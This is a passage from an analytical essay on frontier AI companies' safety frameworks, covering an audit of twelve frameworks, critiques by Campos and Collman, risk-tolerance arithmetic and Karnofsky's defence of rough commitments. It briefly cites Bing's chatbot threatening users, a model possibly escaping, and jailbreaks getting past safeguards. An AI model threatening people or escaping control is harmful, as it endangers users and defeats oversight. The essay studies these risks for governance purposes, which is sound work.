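The overall scores do not measure vagueness. Amazon filled nearly three pages with its security measures, including the encryption standards it uses, and scored higher on security than any other company. It still scored only 18 percent overall, because its framework was weak or silent on so much else. To find out how common each fault is, we have to look at individual criteria:

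| Fault | Closest criterion in the audit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold with no measure | Capability thresholds stated in numbers | 8 of 12 companies scored 10% or less, none above 25% |
| Protection with no measure | Standards for misuse safeguards stated in numbers | None scored above 10% |
| Missing protection | Misuse safeguards defined precisely for every threshold | 8 scored 25% or less, none above 50% |
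| Discretion | Clear policy of halting development if protections fall short | 8 scored 25% or less, none above 50% |
| Missing reasons | Argument that thresholds and protections together keep risk within the tolerance | 9 scored 10% or less, none above 50% |
| Ways out | No separate criterion | At least 4 companies judged some risks relative to competitors or to models already available |

The audit uses the term "key risk indicator" for a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, and "key control indicator" for a measurable stand-in for the strength of the protections. Companies were much better at providing risk indicators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta at least had graded capability thresholds in words, and a few companies had some numbers. Almost no company stated how well a safeguard against misuse must perform. Stelling and colleagues gave the example of requiring that no more than 1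 percent of jailbreaks succeed.

**Risk tolerance.** No company stated the most risk it would accept as both a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1 percent chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. xAI came fairly close, with a limit of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from misuse, but like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, this gives a severity without an acceptable probability. Without a probability, a company can't tell from its limit when to stop, because almost any powerful model has some small chance of contributing to such an outcome. The companies also said almost nothing about how they chose their limits or whether they consulted regulators or the public.

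**Unknown risks.** No company scored above 10 percent for a process to find kinds of risk that it hadn't already listed. Most frameworks cover two to four known kinds, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over a model. Nvidia said that it might test for "emerging risks", which earned it a little credit. OpenAI's 2023 framework had promised a "dedicated workstream" to identify new categories, so a company evidently could write such a commitment. This gap is an omission rather than vagueness, because a framework could define its listed risks perfectly and still leave out one that causes a disaster.

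**Discretion.** Six companies scored 75 percent for explaining how they would decide whether to release a model, one of the better results in the audit. They were much less willing to state what would oblige them to stop. Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its protections fell short, but for models already in use it promised only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". OpenAI promised to halt development at its critical thresholds but did not mention withdrawing models already in use.

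How much this matters depends on what the frameworks are for. If they are mainly meant to help a company learn, discretion may be sensible, because nobody yet knows which protections will work. If they are meant to let outsiders hold the company to its commitments, discretion defeats the purpose. Stelling and colleagues do not choose between these purposes, but they find that the frameworks are better suited to learning than to accountability. Legislators increasingly assume that the frameworks are for accountability. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which also gives companies a new reason to write "may" instead of "will".

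**Independent oversight.** Most companies had no executive responsible for risk and no internal audit of how they manage it. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored well for having a board committee that oversees risk. G42 promised a yearly external audit. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, not of whether the results were safe. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

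These findings on oversight make the loose wording more serious. Company B's loose threshold was acceptable because five outsiders had the power to interpret it. In most of the real frameworks, the thresholds are loose and someone inside the company interprets them, so the company decides what its own commitment means.

### What the scores cannot show

The audit scores only companies' written frameworks. A company may be more careful in practice than its framework suggests, or it may ignore a good framework. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. Rankings also change if the scorer counts other evidence. Stelling and colleagues put Meta at 21 percent and Google DeepMind at 20. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5.

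The audit also checks only whether a commitment exists, not its quality, so a company can earn credit for a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or for an external audit by people without the right expertise. Company A would score well on the criteria for numerical thresholds and Company B would score badly, even though Company B's promise is safer.

Small differences in score mean little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving one score from "partially addressed" to "moderately addressed" would change a company's total by about 0.4 points. Three such changes would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. The paper's totals also differ by a point or two between its main text and its appendix. These variations are too small to explain the gap between 34 percent and 8 percent.

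The authors were not neutral about the standard either. Three of the four, including Campos, had helped write the paper their criteria came from, and Campos had argued since 2023 that AI companies should follow the methods of older industries. The low scores can't show that he was right, because the audit assumes it. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24 percent. The authors disclosed this, and described their benchmark as an aspiration rather than something companies could necessarily achieve now. Their more specific findings depend less on their views, because anyone can search the twelve frameworks for a stated probability of harm.

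The twelve companies may also make the industry look better than it is, because the audit leaves out six others that had promised to publish a framework and had not done so. If each of those counted as zero, the median would fall from 18 percent to about 13 percent.

The rubric by Alaga and colleagues covers some of what the audit misses. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators that make them more concrete. One criterion is how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. Another is how difficult the commitments are to keep, so an impressive promise could lose marks if the company lacks the staff or technology to carry it out. Alaga and colleagues also suggest that auditors with access to confidential documents and key staff could do the grading, which would add evidence about the company's conduct.

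But the rubric leaves much more to the grader's judgement. It gives no examples of commitments that would deserve an A, and the paper acknowledges that graders may disagree and may struggle to tell six grades apart. The paper includes grades only for hypothetical frameworks, so it provides no evidence of how common each fault is in real ones.

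## The objection that the commitments skip the basic steps of risk management

In October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published the first policy, Siméon Campos argued for the standard behind SaferAI's audit. His *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) criticised only METR's outline and Anthropic's policy, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not yet published theirs. He had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and about ten months working on AI standards in European and international bodies.

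### Campos's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To manage a risk, a developer must show that it is below a stated acceptable level.
2. The commitments state no such level.
3. They test for a dangerous capability, which is a symptom of risk, instead of estimating the risk.
4. They include no systematic search for hazards that nobody has listed.
5. A model can therefore pass every test without anyone having shown that it is safe.

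Campos puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a developer that doesn't understand its model can't rule out that the model is dangerous. He argues that engineers can show that a nuclear plant has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a large catastrophe because they understand how reactors work and fail, but that nobody could do the same for GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released.

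Campos pointed to smaller failures in reply to the objection that AI had caused no catastrophe, so those who call it dangerous should supply the evidence. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened users after months of testing, and no developer could prevent jailbreaks. He quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, whose rocket seals had shown damage on earlier flights. Feynman argued that those flights did not guarantee that the next one would be safe, because nobody fully understood the damage. The comparison works best for jailbreaks, because a developer that relies on refusals to keep weapons advice from terrorists knows that this protection is faulty. Bing's threats are much weaker evidence of catastrophic risk.

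The missing risk level matters most where a policy relies on words such as "unlikely". Anthropic reasoned that a level 3 model would not escape by itself, because it was unlikely to survive in the outside world and unlikely to overcome even simple security. Campos asked whether "unlikely" meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could show the chance was below 1 in 1,000, and he found 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 alarming. If a company calls an event unlikely and it then happens, outsiders can't tell whether the company managed the risk badly or had bad luck.

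Campos used an example from METR to show the difference between a symptom and a risk. A developer might set its limit at the point where a model lets most people with a life sciences degree develop a biological weapon about as well as a specialist with a PhD could without AI. It is unclear why the limit should be most people, since 10 percent of them might still be far too many, or might be tolerable. The example can't settle this because, like Karnofsky's later one, it leaves out how many people would try and how much risk is acceptable.

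The protections have the same problem. Campos wrote that he knew of no supporter of these policies who denied that Russia or China would have a significant chance of stealing a model kept at Anthropic's level 3 security. Level 3 might still be good enough if those countries guarded the model well and did little harm with it, but someone would have to estimate how likely that is before calling the security adequate.

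On the search for hazards, Campos pointed out that the worst nuclear accidents had badly surprised people. He wrote that engineers at Chernobyl had not thought the accident possible, and that many things failed at once at Fukushima. He expected similar surprises from AI, for example from capabilities that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

He also tried to estimate the risk that Anthropic had left out. He asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew how likely a level 3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year. Their answers were several times higher than 1 percent, up to 5 percent. This is weak evidence, because he did not report how many people he asked or how they reached their figures, and the people he knew may have been unusually worried. He proposed a better version, in which an independent body would choose a panel of forecasters, AI experts and risk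 managers with a representative range of views. The panel would estimate the yearly chance that China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran would steal a level 3 model, then the chance that the model would leak or help someone build a biological weapon. It would publish its method and most of its results.

Campos described the early policies accurately, and his conclusion follows. A capability test can't show that a model is acceptably safe if nobody has decided what is acceptable. However, METR had presented its policies as a first step, which doesn't have to prove that a model is safe. So how much the argument damages the policies depends on what their writers claimed for them.

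### The overselling charge

Campos thought the commitments claimed too much, starting with the name. "Scaling" means building larger and more capable models, so the name "responsible scaling policy" implies that there is a responsible way to continue. He suggested "voluntary safety commitments" instead. He added that "catastrophic scaling" would be more accurate if the chance of catastrophe was really 1 percent.

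Campos made the same complaint about the contents of the commitments. Anthropic wrote that its policy would require safety standards "appropriate to a model's potential for catastrophic risk", but it had already chosen the protections for level 3 when it was only beginning to measure the biological risks they were supposed to contain. Campos asked whether any result could have made the company discard those protections and stop for two years. METR had published a graph with a "safe region" but had not argued that risk and protection would develop as the graph showed.

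He worried most about governments. A strict policy and a loose one can look alike to a legislator because neither quantifies the details that distinguish them. He expected companies to lobby for the loose version, which seems to offer safety without slowing progress. He therefore wanted each policy to begin by stating that its authors could not show it was sufficient and that governments should not adopt it as regulation.

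METR partly did this in the same month, when it added that its policies were not meant to replace regulation, but Anthropic kept the name. Anthropic also compared its policy with the testing of cars and aircraft, and many readers took its pause commitment as binding despite the escape clause. Both facts support the charge.

Campos still thought METR's safety margins and Anthropic's list of protections were useful, and wanted developers to fit them into an established method of risk management. He thought ISO 31000 was insufficient too, because specialists from fields such as medical devices considered it extremely weak.

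### Planning for hazards that nobody has foreseen

A more thorough search for hazards would not satisfy Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025). Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviews five frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, but the views are their own. They think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds an AI that far surpasses humans, but they argue that readers who are less worried should also find the frameworks inadequate.

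They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. The walkers should avoid the mines they can detect and get better at detecting them, but they also need a way to avoid the mines they can't yet detect. Collman and colleagues found that most companies had tried to deal with the dangers they knew about and that some were doing research to find more, but almost none had planned for dangers they would fail to find.

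In their account, mature industries assume that they have probably missed something important. The petroleum industry, for example, often divides risks into "Known" and "Unknown". A risk is Known only if the company has formally documented it, and either managers have explicitly accepted it or there is a plan to reduce it. Every other risk is Unknown, even if somebody in the company is aware of it. If a technician knows that a valve sticks in cold weather but has never reported it, the valve is an Unknown risk, because nobody with authority has decided what to do about it. After an accident or a near miss, investigators look for such risks and turn them into Known ones.

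Some of the dangers missing from an AI company's framework may already worry one of its engineers, and a reporting system can alert the company to them. Others may be dangers that nobody has imagined, and for those the company needs protections that work even when its list of dangers is incomplete.

Collman and colleagues give several examples of companies that treated an incomplete list of risks as if it were complete. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. In the same policy, it promised to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no way for a model to cause substantial risk. Collman and colleagues would have accepted an estimate that persuasion posed less than some stated risk as a reason to leave it out, but not a lack of understanding. Meta went further and considered only catastrophes for which it could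 identify a causal path and simulate a threat along it.

Another weakness of Anthropic's promise is that it considers each danger separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has overlooked 50 independent ways for a model to cause a disaster, each with a 0.1 percent chance. None would be substantial alone, but together they would carry a risk of about 5 percent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049).

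The companies were also too confident in their tests. Google DeepMind described protections for models "reaching" a dangerous capability level, where Collman and colleagues would have written "assessed as reaching". The second wording allows for false negatives, which are dangerous models that pass the test. Suppose that 20 percent of new models have a dangerous capability, and that the test misses a quarter of those but never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 models, 80 harmless ones and 5 dangerous ones would pass. A model that passed would have about a 6 percent chance of being dangerous, down from 20 percent before the test, but a company that treated every pass as proof of safety would overlook the remaining risk.

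Collman and colleagues argue that sound engineering requires putting a number on uncertainty, even if the number is a guess, and that this should include the chance of disaster from causes nobody has anticipated. Regulators in mature industries don't always require that last estimate, since the FAA and the NRC deal with unforeseen failures mainly through design rules. An AI company could also guard against such failures without estimating their likelihood, for example by restricting access to every new model for its first few months, even if tests had found nothing.

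### Deriving a commitment from a risk tolerance

Campos later helped write *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what the companies should have written. It starts from a risk tolerance and derives the thresholds from it. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process, as the FAA does for aircraft. Until then, they want each company to set its own, publish it and consult the public about it.

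The company then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to harm, with a probability for each step. From this it derives pairs of indicators. Each pair has a key risk indicator, such as the AI model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and a key control indicator, such as how hard the AI model's weights are to steal. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own.

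Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the developer must secure it at the third of RAND's security levels to keep the chance of major economic damage below 1 percent a year. They set the cutoff for major damage at $500 million, but do not show how they get from the 1 percent tolerance to the Cybench score and the security level.

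The invented numbers below show how a company might do it. They cover one danger, in which someone steals the model and a criminal group uses it in an attack that causes more than $500 million in damage. The tolerance is a 1 percent chance per year.

| Step in the risk model | Score below 60%, basic security | Score of 60–80%, basic security | Score of 60–80%, level 3 security |
|---|---|---|---|
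| Someone steals the model during the year | 30% | 30% | 4% |
| A criminal group then attempts a major attack with it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The attack causes more than $500 million in damage | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| **Risk per year** | **0.75%** | **6%** | **0.8%** |

With basic security, the weaker model stays within the tolerance and the stronger one exceeds it sixfold. To find how much security the stronger model needs, the company divides the tolerance by the other two probabilities: 0.01 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05. The chance of theft must therefore be no more than 5 percent a year. If experts estimate it at 4 percent under level 3 security, level 3 is enough.

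The company can now publish its promise: "If a model scores 60 percent or more on Cybench, we will keep it at level 3 security, and we will put development on hold until we can." This is still an if-then commitment, a term Campos and colleagues use and credit to Karnofsky. But if a critic asks why the company chose level 3, the company can now explain its choice, starting with the amount of risk it is willing to impose on other people.

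Any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the required protection determine the third. A company with a tolerance of 0.1 percent would have to keep the chance of theft below 0.5 percent. If it could not improve its security, it would have to limit the model's capability. Campos and colleagues expect this to happen often, because developers have few protections against the worst risks.

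They also apply the tolerance to all dangers combined. If jailbreaks already accounted for half of the 1 percent, theft could account for only the other half. The chance of theft would then have to be below 2.5 percent, and level 3 security would no longer be enough.

The method addresses most of Campos's 2023 complaints because it starts from an acceptable level of risk and ties each test to it. To find hazards that nobody has listed, it relies on open-ended red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company look for any kind of danger. When they find a serious one, the company adds it to the risk model. But the company can't write a pair of indicators for a danger that nobody has found, so the method doesn't fully address the objection from Collman and colleagues.

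For some known dangers, the company can't yet specify the protection either. If a model might cause harm of its own accord, Campos and colleagues want positive evidence that it won't, for example from a reliable method of detecting deception in its internal workings. They acknowledge that no method available in early 2025 could give strong guarantees of this kind for large language models.

### Whether a guessed number adds rigour

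The weak point of the calculation is that experts would have to guess most of the probabilities. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring what a model can do and then surveying experts in several rounds. For example, the experts might identify hacking skills that would let a model raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. But experts who all lack data can agree on a number and still be wrong.

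The guesses can matter more than the rule. Suppose each of the three probabilities behind the example's 0.8 percent could be three times too high or too low. The true risk would be about 0.03 percent if all three were too high and 12 percent if all three were too low, because the chance of theft would then be 12 percent and the other two probabilities would reach 100 percent. The errors are unlikely to all go the same way, but with a range that wide, a company can't show that it has stayed below 1 percent. Outsiders might also trust "0.8 percent" more than "unlikely", even though both rest on the same opinions.

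A company could abuse this without changing its tolerance. If it reduced its estimate of a successful attack from 40 percent to 10 percent, it could accept a 20 percent chance of theft and still claim to be under the limit (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01). It would still have the discretion that the word "unlikely" gave it, but would use it in the risk model, where fewer people would notice.

Campos and colleagues largely accept the technical part of this objection. They write that current methods are "insufficient to rigorously demonstrate" that the protections keep risk below the tolerance, and that the field doesn't understand in detail how AI would cause harm in the real world. As a temporary measure, they would let a company describe the severity of a harm in words and put a number only on its probability. Their example is a limit of 10 percent a year on the chance that a language model enables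 someone to damage critical infrastructure. This approach avoids estimating the damage in dollars but still requires an estimate of the probability.

Collman and colleagues nevertheless make a good case for rough numbers. Even a guess to the nearest factor of ten is useful, because a 20 percent chance of disaster calls for a very different decision from a 0.2 percent chance. They expect people to dispute the numbers, and regard that as much of the point of asking for them. Two people who disagree about whether a model is "safe" may have nothing further to discuss, but if one puts the yearly chance of theft at 4 percent and the other at 40 percent, they can look at the company's security together.

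Some of the steps can also be tested. A company can hire people to try to steal a model, or count how many jailbreaks succeed, just as engineers can start a backup generator thousands of times. Nobody can test how a criminal group would use a stolen model, so that part of the estimate would remain a guess.

A number also makes it easier to learn from failure. Campos's complaint about "unlikely" applies to some extent to "1 percent", because an event with a 1 percent chance sometimes happens. But suppose a company puts the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000, a critic puts it at 1 in 10, and the disaster happens in the first year. That outcome was a hundred times more probable on the critic's estimate than on the company's. If the company had only said "unlikely", there would have been no definite estimate to compare with the critic's. This is little comfort after a catastrophe, but the same reasoning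 works for smaller failures, such as a theft that does no harm.

The best argument for a stated tolerance is that it makes later weakening visible. In 2023, Campos gave this as a main reason for stating one. If a company raises its tolerance from 1 percent to 5, anyone can see that it now accepts five times the risk, but outsiders may never notice if it keeps the phrase "highly unlikely" and applies it to more and more dangerous models. Campos and colleagues worry that capabilities will grow while protections lag behind, with no fixed limit to show how far the risk has risen.

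For this to work, the company would have to publish both the risk model and the tolerance, with a reason for every change. Otherwise it could lower its estimates in private, as in the example above. If some details would help an attacker, the company could share them only with a regulator or an auditor. Under those conditions, guessed numbers would make a company more accountable, even if the numbers were poor. They would not meet Campos's 2023 standard of showing that the risk is acceptably low.

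Campos wrote that the difficulty of meeting this standard did not justify lowering it when billions of lives were at stake. Collman and colleagues are slightly more flexible and would have a developer either stop or explain openly why the risk is worth taking. They also concede that new industries usually need decades of trial and error to learn good risk management, and that society tolerated this for cars because a car crash can't end civilisation. Applied strictly, Campos's standard would have required companies to stop building more capable models until someone found a better way to estimate the risk. A company unwilling to stop would still have had to choose between publishing a rough commitment and publishing none.

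## The reply that the alternative is waiting

Critics such as Campos compare the early commitments with what a nuclear regulator would demand, while Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares them with what companies would probably have done otherwise. He argues that if policymakers regulate too early, or press companies too early to follow voluntary standards, the rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but if they wait, the public may have to live with high risk. More research would help, but it could easily take decades to produce a mature understanding. He therefore wants companies to develop risk management the way they develop products, by publishing something rough, trying it, noticing what is wrong and revising it.

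### The six premises

His argument has six premises:

1. The published commitments are vague and thinly justified.
2. Nobody can yet assess the risks rigorously, because the dangerous systems do not exist and there are no past cases or statistics to study.
3. Mature risk management for AI could take decades.
4. The realistic alternative to rough commitments is therefore to hold off on risk management.
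5. Companies can try rough commitments, find out what is wrong with them and improve them.
6. In the meantime, even rough commitments reduce some of the risk.

Karnofsky states the first five, mostly qualified with "may" or "could". His argument also depends on the sixth, but he does not argue for it in the article. If dangerous models arrive before companies have finished learning, commitments that only helped them learn will not have protected anyone.

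Karnofsky supports premise 2 by contrasting AI with nuclear power, where analysts study a limited set of failures that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. AI could automate anything a human mind can do, so the worries range from lost privacy and lost jobs to AI agents that disempower humans. Even for chemical and biological weapons, a developer would want to know which weapons a model could help with, at which steps, for which people, and how much. Karnofsky thinks developers may not be able to get well-grounded answers until dangerous systems exist, and by then the risk may already be significant.

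This could excuse a company for having no reliable estimate of its risk. It is a weaker excuse for having no risk tolerance, because a company can choose its tolerance without data on AI attacks.

In premise 4, Karnofsky rejects proposals to delay AI development until risk management is mature, as well as proposals to delay regulation until then while development continues. He finds both unappealing and unrealistic, given how long the wait could be. He does not oppose a pause in principle, and wrote in 2023 that if everyone shared his view of the risks, there would be a global pause backed by regulation. He and Campos therefore disagree more about what companies and governments can be persuaded to do than about what would be safest.

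Karnofsky also has a stake in that judgement, since he disclosed family and financial ties to AI companies in the article. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he adds that he began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025, a few weeks after the article appeared. These ties are a good reason to look for evidence from outside the companies before accepting premise 4, though they don't make it false.

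### The minimum viable product

Karnofsky calls the early commitments "a sort of minimum viable product", a term from start-ups. Ries (2009), in *Building the Minimum Viable Product*, presents it as a middle way between two habits. Some founders spend years perfecting a product in secret and then discover that nobody wants it. Others release whatever they have and do what customers ask, but even a few customers will have many opinions. Ries tells founders to release the smallest set of features that will start a useful conversation with enthusiastic early customers. Since founders always think they need too much, he suggests halving their first idea three times, to an eighth of its original size. If customers then complain about a missing feature, the company can build it.

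The early frameworks fit this description quite well. Google DeepMind ended its framework with a list of work for future versions, much like a product roadmap. Campos criticized omissions in Anthropic's first policy within weeks of its release.

But Ries also calls it "perfectly rational" for a company with only one shot to build the best product it can. Advice on learning from failure often includes a similar condition. A summary from NC State tells managers to limit the consequences of failure by testing on a small scale before they invest heavily. When a new app fails, its makers lose money and its users go back to the old one. If a protection against a biological weapon fails, millions of people who never agreed to try it could die. By the time the developer learned that its protection was inadequate, it would be too late to help them.

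The developer would more likely hear nothing. Ries considers this the worst fate for a product, because nobody cares enough to complain and the company learns nothing. For a protection against rare disasters, silence is normal and easy to mistake for success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent under weak protections and 0.1 percent under strong ones. Five years would pass without a catastrophe about 90 percent of the time under weak protections and 99.5 percent of the time under strong ones. Someone who initially thought a company's protections were equally likely to be weak or strong would, after five such years, still see a 48 percent chance that they were weak.

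### Learning before anyone is harmed

A defender of the comparison can answer that companies release their commitments early, while their models are still harmless, so a commitment can fail without doing much damage. If a red team gets past the safeguards on a model that could not help a terrorist, the company finds the weakness and nobody is hurt. The company can also learn from near misses, such as an attempted theft that someone notices only by luck, and rehearse the protections it will need later.

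The Carnegie Endowment primer describes an experiment that doesn't need an AI model. Novices attempt laboratory tasks while a human expert, standing in for a future AI, advises them in an online chat. A control group attempts the same tasks without advice. Researchers can see which steps are hardest and when advice helps most, then turn the transcripts into quick tests for real models. If the advice makes little difference, the danger may be smaller than people feared.

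Writing things down can help too. When Anthropic activated its level 3 protections in May 2025, it wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed the protections met its standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found that collecting the information in one place made the biggest remaining weaknesses much easier to see.

These methods answer much of the objection, but their results can mislead. A model that seems harmless in a test may become dangerous when someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. Tests can also overstate the danger, because a model may only have memorised similar tasks.

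Results can also leave it unclear whether the risk is high or low. Anthropic activated those protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work, including a well-resourced randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this the "grey zone". He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would cross early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for a warning to persuade governments.

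Companies also have to learn fast enough. Suppose a company's protections start with a 40 percent chance of failing against a serious attack, and each revision halves that chance. The company would need six revisions to get below 1 percent (0.4 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.006). That would take six years at one revision a year, or a year and a half at one every three months. If a dangerous model were two years away, only the faster schedule would get below 1 percent in time.

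### What critics should measure

Karnofsky expected scholars to attack the commitments for their lack of rigour, but his advice to critics centres on speed. He suggested it might be more productive to ask how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list and eventually resolve the key open questions. He was not satisfied with companies' progress, because by December 2024 he had seen few public revisions, and many companies had published no commitments at all.

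The arithmetic above assumes that every revision is an improvement. If revisions weakened the protections, more frequent revision would weaken them faster. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* advertised "a more flexible and nuanced approach" in the policy's second version. Anthropic had refined its process for evaluating models but had also widened its escape clause. A critic who only counted revisions would give Anthropic credit for both changes.

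The test of open questions is better because outsiders can check whether a company has answered the questions it said it would. A participant in the online dialogue *What's up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* called Anthropic's policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions" and thought this was probably acceptable. Anthropic's promise to write its level 4 protections before its models reached level 3 is a good example, because it identified a gap and set a deadline for filling it.

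But companies choose which questions to list. Campos asked how much risk was acceptable because the policies he read did not specify it. If critics stopped demanding rigour, the companies alone would decide which questions their policies had to answer. A company can also answer a question without committing to anything specific, for example by promising "appropriate" security.

Critics can recognise some progress without agreeing on a standard. If a company replaces "highly unlikely" with "less than 1 percent a year" and changes nothing else, its commitment is clearer. But many revisions are mixed. If a new version requires better safeguards against jailbreaks but allows weaker security against theft, critics can't call it progress without estimating how the two changes affect the total risk. Karnofsky says companies can't yet do that kind of analysis rigorously, so critics would have to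 rely on rough numbers like those Campos wants.

Karnofsky's advice is useful for comparing two versions of a framework, but it doesn't establish whether either version is safe enough. A company that cuts the failure rate of its safeguards from 40 percent to 20 percent still needs a standard for deciding whether 20 percent is low enough to release the model.

By 2026 Karnofsky's advice had changed somewhat. He asked people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that change is good or bad in itself. That is more sensible than counting revisions, but it requires critics to have a view about what a good policy would achieve.

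### A promise that is easy to change

Premises 5 and 6 also conflict. A company learns fastest if it can change its commitment easily, but a commitment restrains the company only if it is hard to change when it becomes inconvenient. Software companies rarely have this problem, because few people treat the first version of an app as a promise.

Karnofsky always thought of Anthropic's original policy as a "v1", and it frustrated him that people came to treat it as a "sacred cow". If he had expected this, he would have argued for a far less ambitious first version. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic reported hearing from Anthropic employees on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another objection was that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible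 Scaling Policy v3*, also treats the revision as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises.

Karnofsky replies that a commitment can influence a company without being unbreakable, because it is embarrassing to miss a standard that you have publicly associated with safety. He adds that Anthropic could not in practice revise its policy whenever it liked. He began pushing for the third version in February 2025, and the company published it a year later.

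This friction has some value, but Anthropic decides how much there is. As a compromise, a company could be free to tighten its commitments but need outsiders' consent, or a long period of public notice, before loosening them. Karnofsky would probably object that strict commitments can be mistakes too. He worries that they can tie up safety staff in work that does little good, or encourage people to follow the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose. Under this compromise, a company would correct such mistakes more slowly, but outsiders would have more reason to believe the commitments that remained.

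### How Christiano and Hubinger defended the policies

Paul Christiano, the researcher whom METR credited with much of the original idea, had defended the policies in 2023. Karnofsky defended commitments despite their vagueness, but Christiano thought a vague promise to improve safety later was not enough. He liked Anthropic's policy partly because it named specific test results that would trigger level 3. He thought the chance of reaching that threshold before an irreversible catastrophe was well over 90 percent. He also called the tests extremely rough and wanted independent oversight of changes to the policy.

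Christiano welcomed the kind of criticism that Karnofsky would later play down. He argued that when critics show specifically how a policy fails to manage risk, they push companies to improve and give legislators grounds to demand more. He guessed that a very good policy could reduce the risk tenfold. If the chance of human extinction were 10 percent, that would still leave 1 percent, and he thought people could reasonably complain that private companies imposing such a risk were not "responsible".

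Karnofsky's argument also requires that rough commitments not displace something better, a condition Christiano openly acknowledged. He believed the commitments would make effective regulation more likely, and wrote that he would have had significant reservations about them if he had believed the opposite.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued that people who wanted a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and that companies could write this condition into their commitments. He accepted that nobody yet knew how to show that a model capable of taking over was safe, so he wanted each policy to leave an explicit blank for that test. If researchers had not filled the blank by the time models became that capable, companies would have to stop.

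Hubinger deals with vagueness better than Karnofsky does, because Hubinger's rule covers the time before anyone has specified a missing test. If a company must stop when it reaches a gap in its policy, it loses time and money itself instead of putting other people's safety at risk by continuing. But this works only if the company really stops, and competition gives it a reason to fill the gap with an easy test. Karnofsky had less faith in companies stopping voluntarily. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* records that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of his core goals.

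Hubinger hoped that governments would turn the policies into binding rules before the hardest tests became necessary. He presented this as one way for things to go well, not necessarily as what he expected. In 2026 a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, apparently Hubinger himself, wrote that the case for the policies had depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which was now extremely unlikely.

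### The part left to governments

In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky wrote that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low and would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. As dangerous capabilities became cheaper to build, more developers would have them, and some would follow no commitments. He wanted governments eventually to regulate AI companies more strictly than the companies would regulate themselves. He also warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not be ready to contain them.

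Governments cannot easily copy the start-up method. A company can revise its framework freely, but every change to a law means a new political fight, perhaps with a different balance of power. Karnofsky therefore suggested laws that leave room for learning. A law could require companies to publish risk management practices and have third parties audit them, while leaving the details to the companies. Governments could set up expert institutes that publish advice but have few powers at first, or give courts general guidance on lawsuits over AI harms. After he joined Anthropic, he still saw companies as a place to test policies. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, includes "prototyping policies regulators could mandate" among the ways he thinks an AI company can reduce risk.

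The September 2024 primer raised the possibility that commitments would be mature enough to serve as a basis for regulation in about two years. By February 2026, Karnofsky was disappointed by how little interest there was in regulation he would consider sufficient. Some new laws required companies to have a safety framework, but he did not think governments had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause under stated conditions. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion disagreed, pointing out that under the European Union's code of practice for AI, developers are already supposed to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable.

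## Could the risks have been assessed rigorously in advance?

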